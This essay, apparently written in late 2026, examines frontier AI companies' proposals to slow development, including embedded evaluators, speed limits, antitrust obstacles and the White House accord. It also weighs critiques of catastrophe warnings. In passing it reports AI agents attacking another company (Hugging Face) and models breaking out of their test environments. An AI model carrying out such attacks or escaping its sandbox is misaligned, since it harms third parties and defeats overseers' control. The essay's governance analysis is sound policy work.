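Amodei agrees with Zuckerberg that competition can push AI companies towards safety, and he founded Anthropic partly on that belief, but he no longer thinks competition is enough. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also want some outside check on frontier developers, though each has proposed a different one.

### The race to the top

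In his November essay, Amodei explains how he expects one careful company to improve the others. Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and a few people with job offers from several laboratories choose Anthropic because of it. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "race to the top", and he denies that it means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

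The history of safety plans partly supports him. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and California later made such plans compulsory. But companies also copy each other's carelessness. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its plan so that it could relax its own safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension, because a company that is ahead sets a more influential example but also makes everyone else hurry. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead. He may be right, but nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

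### Why slow down in 2026 but not in 2023?

When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei asked what they would do with the extra time. He thought that year's models were too simple to teach researchers much. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and researchers spent that time on alignment.

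He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its own successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which he refuses to treat as one company's failure. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wants every frontier developer to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

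His account of 2023 is open to objection. Extra time is useful for more than laboratory experiments. Legislators need it to write laws, and evaluators need it to hire staff and learn their trade, which they could have begun doing with weak models. It is also easy to keep saying that it is too early. Amodei said so about SB 1047 in June 2024, a little over two years before he asked for something much stricter.

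Commercial interest may also explain some of these calls. On 14 March 2023 Anthropic released its first Claude model, and on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, which was better. Anthropic would have been behind in a freeze that spring but would be among the leaders in one now. The timing of Amodei's call therefore suits Anthropic, but it also fits the reasons he gives, since the attack and the acceleration both happened in 2026. Musk's timing was also convenient, because he signed the 2023 pause letter in the same month that he set up xAI, which did not yet have a model.

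### Three steps, then five principles

Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Huamani reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. Assessing training matters because a test before release would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

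In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance. Amodei says the steps need not come in this order.

In November he proposed five principles for an American law:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
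2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the developers.
3. Evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement. This is where the wait of 60 to 90 days belongs.
5. The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

Anthropic's CEO would let the government block risky training. His demands grew quickly. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he was calling for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net for people who lose work to AI.

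### The employees' letter

Many people who build these models had already asked for a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted both technical tools and rules for using them.

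*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers wanted a slowdown to be possible in case the technology advanced faster than its developers could manage, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This makes sense even for someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary, because governments can't invent a method of inspecting data centres in the middle of an emergency.

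Amodei signed the letter, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, seven weeks before his chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown.

The signers are a self-selected fraction of the companies' staff, so the letter doesn't show what most employees think. Many probably own shares that would lose value if a slowdown hurt their employer, or gain value if it protected their employer's lead. But they knew the technology firsthand, and their request was modest.

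### Altman, from licences to pacing

Altman has changed his position more often than anyone else in this debate. The table includes some statements by OpenAI that he did not write.

| Date | Proposal |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | Governments should regulate superhuman AI. Past a certain point, a person might have to approve each round of a program's self-improvement |
| 16 May 2023 | A US agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Developers should meet safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent auditors should check them |
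| 22 May 2023 | An international agency should inspect the most advanced projects. Developers might agree to limit how much capabilities grow each year |
| August 2024 | Congress should regulate frontier models, and California should not pass SB 1047 |
| 8 May 2025 | Congress should pass one light set of national rules. Requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| June 2026 | The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should become its main evaluator of frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement |
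| September 2026 | National safety requirements should be mandatory, and progress should be slower than it could be |
| November 2026 | Limits should apply to how capable AI becomes relative to the people controlling it |

Sam Altman had already raised the idea of pacing in the proposal he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever on 22 May 2023. Between 2023 and 2025 he dropped his call for government licences, and he has not clearly renewed it. A person can consistently believe that officials should not approve each model and that all developers should move more slowly. It is much harder to reconcile Altman's 2023 support for a licensing agency with his statement two years later that requiring government approval would be "disastrous".

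Politics may explain that reversal. In 2023 senators of both parties were inviting Altman to suggest rules, but in 2025 he appeared before a committee whose chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted as few as possible. By then OpenAI was also raising enormous sums for data centres. Politics explains his position in 2026 less well, because Trump opposed the slowdown that Altman supported. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and Altman's request for regulation may have served as an apology.

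OpenAI's more recent statements are unusually explicit. Days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to support international rules on "when and how development should slow or stop". Huamani reports that Altman wrote that competitive pressure on America should never justify recklessness.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the June framework, points out that the duties it lists have to be put in place in order, and that OpenAI did not state what has to come first. For example, a law can require a developer to test for severe risks, but it achieves little until people agree on the tests.

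### Who should do the checking?

Hassabis wants the industry to fund a standards body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), that would write test protocols and carry out tests in areas that affect national security.

FINRA is private, but federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong to it. It can fine or expel members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most changes to its rules. If an AI body had none of this legal backing, a developer that disliked its findings could leave.

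Musk would have competing AI companies check one another, and he told The Economist that they would "have an incentive to keep the others honest". This would avoid relying on skilled officials, who he worries are in short supply.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results, including unflattering ones. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but still allowed access for safety testing. Rivals can evidently test each other's models even during a dispute. But these models were already on sale, and a company has more to lose by showing a rival an unreleased one. The rival might also exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor, or overlook it in return for the same favour later.

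American nuclear operators have inspected each other with more success. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers from other companies to examine each plant. They had an advantage over AI companies because most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, and because a federal regulator could close a plant whose operator ignored bad findings.

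Satya Nadella of Microsoft likes the idea of embedded evaluators, but he wants other companies, countries and academic fields to have a say in the effort. Microsoft has its own interest here, since it sells AI services based on several companies' models. But it also has financial ties to its rivals, since it owns a large share of OpenAI and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

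Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shares the aim but thinks Anthropic adds to the danger by treating Claude too much like a person. He warned in August 2025 that people who believe an AI system is conscious will start to demand rights for it. If they succeeded, a misbehaving model would be harder to switch off. His criticism is of how Anthropic builds Claude, and it would apply however quickly AI was developed.

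### Why ask for a rule that you could follow alone?

Sacks replied to all of them that nobody needs permission to slow down. Legally, he is right, since no law requires a company to train its next model as soon as it can. So if Amodei and Altman believe their own warnings, why do they wait for Congress?

One answer comes from game theory. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to pace themselves or race. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for each developer, with A's first.

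| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paced.

If a law takes 2 points from any developer that races, racing earns 2 instead of 4 against a developer that paces, and 0 instead of 2 against one that races. Each company then does better by pacing, and both get 3. A company can therefore honestly want this law and still race until it takes effect.

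The economist Thomas Schelling described the same situation among ice hockey players in 1973. Few wore helmets, although they knew the danger, because a helmet put a player at a slight disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear one, but that nobody would mind if the league required helmets for everyone.

Anthropic has behaved much as the game predicts. In February 2026 it dropped its 2023 promise to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping on its own would not help anyone while competitors advanced quickly. Seven months later the company called for everyone to slow down together.

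Sacks could strengthen his argument by disputing the value of 4 assigned to winning the race. A developer that really fears losing control of its own system should value winning less. If winning is worth only 2, company A prefers to slow down as long as B does, and to race only if B races. The companies could then slow down without fines if they trusted each other enough to start, and evaluators inside both companies could provide that trust.

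That supports part of what Sacks wants, because frightened companies could slow down without a law. But this works only if every important developer is frightened. Zuckerberg has said that each laboratory should set its own pace, and a single company that still expects the 4 shown in the table can force the others back into the race.

Companies also play this game many times. If B would answer one round of racing by racing forever, A expects racing to gain it 1 point now and lose it 1 point in every later round. If a point in the next round is worth *d* today, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). A keeps pacing if this is at least 1, which means that *d* is at least one half. A company that cares enough about its future could therefore cooperate without any law. But it has to be able to tell when a rival is racing, and the reasoning fails if one round of racing can win the whole contest,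 which is what people fear from recursive self-improvement.

None of this proves that a particular company is sincere. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would also ask for a law, and Anthropic's leaked bill showed that a company's detailed requests can be much weaker than its speeches. Sacrifices a company makes before anyone forces it to are better evidence. Anthropic has since made a few, including the six-week delay to its next model, but they are small.

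### Could the companies just agree among themselves?

If one company can't slow down alone, several might sign a contract to do it together. Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. His legal concern is reasonable, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among the leading sellers to delay better products could well be one.

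Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

Agreements about technology can be illegal too. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the others. The case also shows why competition authorities distrust such agreements, since the companies were holding back an improvement that the public wanted.

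Even a friendly president can't fully protect AI companies from antitrust suits if they agree among themselves to slow down. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. The Justice Department might choose not to sue AI companies, but states and customers could.

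So antitrust law is a good reply to Sacks about joint limits on speed, but it does not excuse a company from slowing down by itself. It also usually allows competitors to cooperate on safety by setting technical standards, sharing news of dangerous faults and lobbying for a law. Congress could permit more cooperation. During the covid-19 pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under official supervision, with some protection from antitrust suits.

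### Evaluators without power

Amodei's plan also has critics who want more regulation, such as Karpf, who doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But those supervisors act for the state, and they can enter a bank without its consent and order it to change what it does. METR, the kind of evaluator Amodei has in mind, works only with a company's permission, and it could not overrule Anthropic's decision to redact evidence from METR's report this autumn.

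State power does not guarantee independence, either. Carmen Segarra, an examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who worked inside Goldman Sachs, said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding against Goldman and fired her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a court threw out her lawsuit. People who work inside a company every day can start to share its views, whoever pays them. Rotating the evaluators and publishing their disagreements with the company would help under either system.

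Embedded evaluators are still worth having. They could have noticed the Hugging Face attack before the victim did, and a company that breaks a promise while evaluators are watching risks its reputation. Amodei also wants a law to make them compulsory, so part of Karpf's objection applies only to the current voluntary version.

### A slowdown measured in weeks

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, says the plan is too weak. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, expects the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days to gain less than six months.

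That is awkward for Amodei, who wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks even two years would be too short.

Amodei could answer that the wait is only one of his five principles, and that a law to pace the whole frontier might slow development much more, though how much more depends on limits he has only outlined. He can also say that a modest law is more likely to pass, and that inspectors already in place could enforce a stricter one later. But if Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the speed limits in their present form would mostly give evaluators time to test each new model, and researchers would gain little time for the harder problems.

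### What the White House accord commits companies to

The most visible result so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, the statement from Trump's lunch with the executives. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump published the two-page text on Truth Social and ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

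Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang signed it, along with Sundar Pichai for Google and Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft is not among the six companies that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) list in *AISN #83*. The long extracts in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) set out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
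2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible way to organise a safety programme, and banks use a similar one. It covers models in training, which many proposed laws do not. The passage about breaking into systems addresses incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed, in which models had reached beyond their test environments. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

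None of the four layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI or gives officials a role in judging the results, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Amodei gives the accord too much credit when he writes that it "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. A company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits once a year and has no badge.

Zuckerberg called the accord a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still decide how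 much oversight they get (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

How AI companies handled earlier promises suggests what to expect from later ones. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. Companies got no credit for promises they kept without disclosing it, so they may have kept more than the scores show, but the public had no way to tell.

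The signers of the new accord added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Huang signed the accord two weeks after telling the Dreamforce audience that no new laws were necessary.

On Amodei's first step, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and OpenAI has promised to admit them. There has been less progress on his third step. The US and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

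| Commitment | Who is committed | Fine for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | None |
| A 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic, as a trial | None |
| Four layers of controls and audits | The six companies in the accord | None |
| A published safety plan under California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

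Only the last of these is binding under a law written for AI, and it predates the argument about pacing. Prosecutors might treat some broken promises as deceiving the public, but they would have to prove it under general consumer law. To bind itself more firmly, a company could write its new promises into the plan it publishes under SB 53, and California could then fine it for breaking them. The company could still change the plan later, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

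## Does warning of catastrophe do harm of its own?

To get evaluators or speed limits into law, Amodei and his allies have to convince people that AI could be catastrophic. Their critics say that spreading this fear does damage whether or not a law follows. They have accused people who give such warnings of causing deaths, scaring off investors, drawing attention away from present harms, eroding public trust, helping to bring about a world government and inspiring violence.

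### Does a slower pace kill people?

Andreessen (2023) makes the most serious accusation in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He expects AI to fix "scores of common causes of death", from car crashes to pandemics and wartime friendly fire. His firm, which has invested in many AI start-ups, published the essay.

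The argument is stronger than the word "murder" suggests. Suppose AI would produce a cure for a disease in 2035, and a slowdown delays it until 2036. Everyone the disease kills in that year would have lived without the slowdown. Nobody will know who those people were, so politicians can easily ignore them. Officials who approve a deadly drug are much more likely to end up in the newspapers than officials who approve a good drug a year late.

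Caution can also save lives. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, and Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for more evidence. While the company waited, doctors abroad found that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. The first question is a weaker reply now than it was in 2023, because a slowdown would apply to general models, which medical researchers also use. But they could keep using existing models, and a new drug needs years of trials however quickly they discover it.

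Andreessen doesn't say how many deaths a delay would cause, but the argument depends on that number. If a delay causes *L* deaths and a catastrophe would kill *N* people, the delay prevents as many deaths as it causes, on average, when it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by *L*/*N*. The table assumes a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive.

| Lives that a year's delay costs | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
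|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.125 percentage points |
| 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

One million is slightly fewer than the number of people who die on the world's roads each year. The sixty million in the last row is roughly the number who die each year from all causes, so reaching it would require AI to prevent every death.

These reductions are small compared with the risk that many researchers fear. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a delay that causes 1 million deaths needs to remove only one four-hundredth of that risk to save as many lives. But someone who puts the whole risk at 0.01% should oppose that delay even if it made AI safe. The arithmetic can't settle the argument between Andreessen and the people he criticises, because they disagree about whether the risk is real.

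Nobody knows the inputs either. AI might save far more or far fewer lives than the number used in the table, and delaying frontier models by a year might delay their use in hospitals by much less. A catastrophe might kill 80 million people instead of everyone, which would make each break-even figure a hundred times larger. The effect of a delay on the risk is the hardest input to estimate, and even Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much a two-year delay would achieve. If a delay let a less careful country take the lead, it could lead to more deaths both by postponing AI's medical benefits and by raising the risk of catastrophe.

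The calculation also leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Counting them would make the break-even figures far smaller, but philosophers disagree about whether they should count. Andreessen has more reason than most to count them, since he hopes for a population of 50 billion or more, spread over several planets.

The manifesto also names "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" as parts of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, objects to this. He calls himself a techno-optimist too, but thinks that a good future requires working on the risks and that the people who point them out are not the enemy.

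### Has fear scared off the money?

Huang made a milder complaint on the podcast No Priors in January 2026. He said 90% of the messaging was about the end of the world, and "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", according to TechSpot. He also said the chief executives who talk to governments were "obviously" advocating for themselves, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). Nvidia sells more chips when investment in AI grows, and it declined to elaborate.

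His reasoning is plausible. Making a model more reliable costs money, and a frightened investor may put that money into something else. But he gave no source for the 90% and no example of an investment that fear had prevented.

The broad investment figures don't support Huang's claim. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Swoboda and colleagues. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out that year. Funding might have grown even faster without them, so this doesn't refute Huang, but the warnings didn't stop the boom. Much of the money for safety research on catastrophic risks comes from donors who believe the warnings, such as Open Philanthropy.

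Some people have also funded AI because they feared it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they announced OpenAI, with pledges of $1 billion. This should trouble safety advocates more than Huang's complaint does, because fear of AI helped start a race to build it.

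### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Researchers who study present harms, such as bias and misinformation, make nearly the opposite complaint to Huang's. They think talk of extinction attracts investment and distracts people from those harms. A *Nature* editorial made this case in June 2023.

Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

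- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate over policy while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It makes politicians write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone. They find the argument largely unsupported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment than the warnings are. Executives also dominated debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes.

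These are good examples, but only examples, and the paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a team that spends its time removing bias from training data may do little to prevent a takeover.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, people then rated AI's capabilities; in the second, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter; and in the third, all of these. If the extinction headlines distracted people, the ratings for present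 harms should have fallen.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of the extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 |
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12, possibly chance |
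| How much present harms would matter | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline |
| How much present harms would matter | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11, probably chance |

The headlines made people take catastrophe a little more seriously without making them reliably less concerned about present harms. Concern about present harms dropped in the second experiment, which would support the critics, but the drop did not recur in the third, which was larger. In every group of the third experiment, people still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

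Reading five headlines in one afternoon is a poor substitute for following the news for years. The participants came from a website that pays people to take surveys, and the researchers balanced the sample only for ideology and gender. The experiments also can't show how warnings of catastrophe affect funding or officials' time, which is a large part of the complaint. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers who study present harms see the camp focused on catastrophe as better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential posts. A newspaper reader can worry about both kinds of harm, but a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Legislators often don't have to choose, because the two camps want many of the same laws.

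### Have the warnings been wrong too often?

People may also stop listening after too many false alarms. In September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on pacing, *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) proposed treating the people who build frontier AI as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". Sharp thinks most of them are sincere, but he argues that they present all evidence as ominous, assume humans will be powerless to respond, and frighten people who are too busy to check. His first example is OpenAI's GPT-2.

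OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, warning that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and said it was not sure that holding back the rest was right. It released larger versions in May and August while it and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates built their own copy of the full model that August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

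The harm that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not appear. But OpenAI had warned of spam and fake news, not of a disaster, and had described the delayed release as an experiment. Stronger models later brought some of that harm. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert propaganda campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that were using its models. It said the models had not won any of them a much larger audience.

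Sharp also cites later warnings by Amodei.

| Warning | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 could help people to produce fake news and spam (February 2019) | No strong evidence of misuse when OpenAI released the full model |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20% within one to five years (May 2025) | Has not happened; the period ends in 2030 |
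| A swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months (September 2026) | Has not happened; the period ends in September 2027 |
| AI has a 10% to 25% chance of going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | No date, so events can't yet prove it wrong |

Only the first warning can be judged so far, which is little evidence for calling anyone "often wrong". The record doesn't show much success either. Sharp's complaint about unfalsifiable fears applies to the last warning but not to the swarm forecast, which anyone can check within a year.

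Uncertain warnings are also harder to judge than definite predictions. If somebody correctly says that a disaster has a 10% chance, nothing happens nine times out of ten. Listeners may remember only that nothing happened, and the speaker can keep replying that a 10% risk usually doesn't happen. A forecaster can avoid this problem by making many smaller forecasts with dates, so that others can count how many of the "10%" events occur.

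False alarms can be deadly in other fields. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, probably because people had learned to ignore the warnings.

Nobody appears to have measured whether GPT-2 had a similar effect on trust in AI warnings. The available evidence suggests that people still listen. Headlines about extinction changed opinions in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments five years after GPT-2, and Coxon's resignation posts reached a huge audience, though audience size is weak evidence of how many people believed him. Officials may also have lost patience sooner than the public.

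### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel's fear is that people will believe the warnings and accept a tyrant as the cure. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, who in Christian prophecy rises to power shortly before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives a fairly sympathetic account from the recordings. The political part of the argument runs roughly as follows:

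- People hear constantly that AI, nuclear war or climate change could end the world.
- The usual answer is a global authority strong enough to prevent it.
- Someone who promises "peace and safety" can then take over that authority and rule everyone.

In the lectures, Thiel called three people "legionnaires of the Antichrist": Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for two decades, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Thiel used to fund Yudkowsky's work, according to a Gizmodo headline. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that in Thiel's account such people serve the Antichrist without knowing it.

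This argument doesn't depend on the theology. A worldwide ban on dangerous AI would need inspectors with access to every large data centre, and a later ruler could abuse that access. Fear has expanded state power before, and Thiel mentions the Patriot Act of 2001 as an example. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the US government had used the act to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls.

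Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks, while years of warnings about al-Qaeda had led to no comparable law. After an AI disaster, frightened voters would probably accept much harsher controls than anything Amodei has proposed. Anyone who shares Thiel's fear of emergency powers therefore has a good reason to prevent such a disaster.

International inspection also doesn't have to become a world government. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states, has inspected chemical plants since 1997 without an army or the power to arrest anyone. AI inspectors might need more access than chemical inspectors have, and Thiel could fairly ask who would supervise them.

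Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments, and the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might find this software useful. Thiel's business interest doesn't make his argument wrong. Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that if the people who write AI rules are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss whether a particular rule is good.

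Thiel has since moved towards attacking people's motives. In lectures in Nashville in September and October 2026, he said that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). Even if he is right, their motives don't affect whether AI is dangerous.

### The attack on Altman's home

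On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco, injuring nobody. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan who was allegedly trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters with a chair, according to Fortune. Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document about humanity's "impending extinction" from AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The state charged him with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco.

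Several people in the industry and the government blamed safety advocates for the attack. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that the doomers should look at "what they have helped incite", and called it the "logical outcome" of believing that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence (The Verge). Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that such ideas "do have consequences" (quoted in NonZero Newsletter). Andreessen said that people who preach an apocalypse bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, according to The AI Daily Brief. Altman first blamed a critical article about him, then said he regretted his choice of words.

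The same newsletter summarises an essay that makes the best argument for a link between these warnings and violence. According to the essay, people who believe AI is about to kill everyone would struggle to morally justify only writing articles, so a few of them will turn to violence, however often the movement's leaders condemn it.

Safety advocates answer that violence would not help prevent a catastrophe. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz writes that violence would be wrong even if it worked, and that nothing hurts the cause more. Killing one executive would not stop his company or its rivals, and the laws that advocates want depend on public sympathy. About two years before the attack, the accused man had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. He posted 34 messages there. PauseAI disclosed this itself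 and condemned the attack.

Garry's List, a political group founded by Y Combinator head Garry Tan, makes the more specific charge that PauseAI's moderators deleted another member's warning about violent talk instead of acting on it. If that is true, PauseAI missed a chance to prevent harm, whether or not its views on AI are right.

Andreessen's claim about legal responsibility is weak. The Supreme Court ruled in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that an American state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is meant to provoke immediate lawless action and is likely to do so. A book that asks governments to ban superintelligence is far from meeting this test.

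The moral claim is harder to dismiss, because if the prosecutors are right about the document, at least the man's stated reason came from warnings of extinction. But KTVZ reports that he had also written about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. That case had nothing to do with AI risk. One attack can't show whether the warnings have made violence more common.

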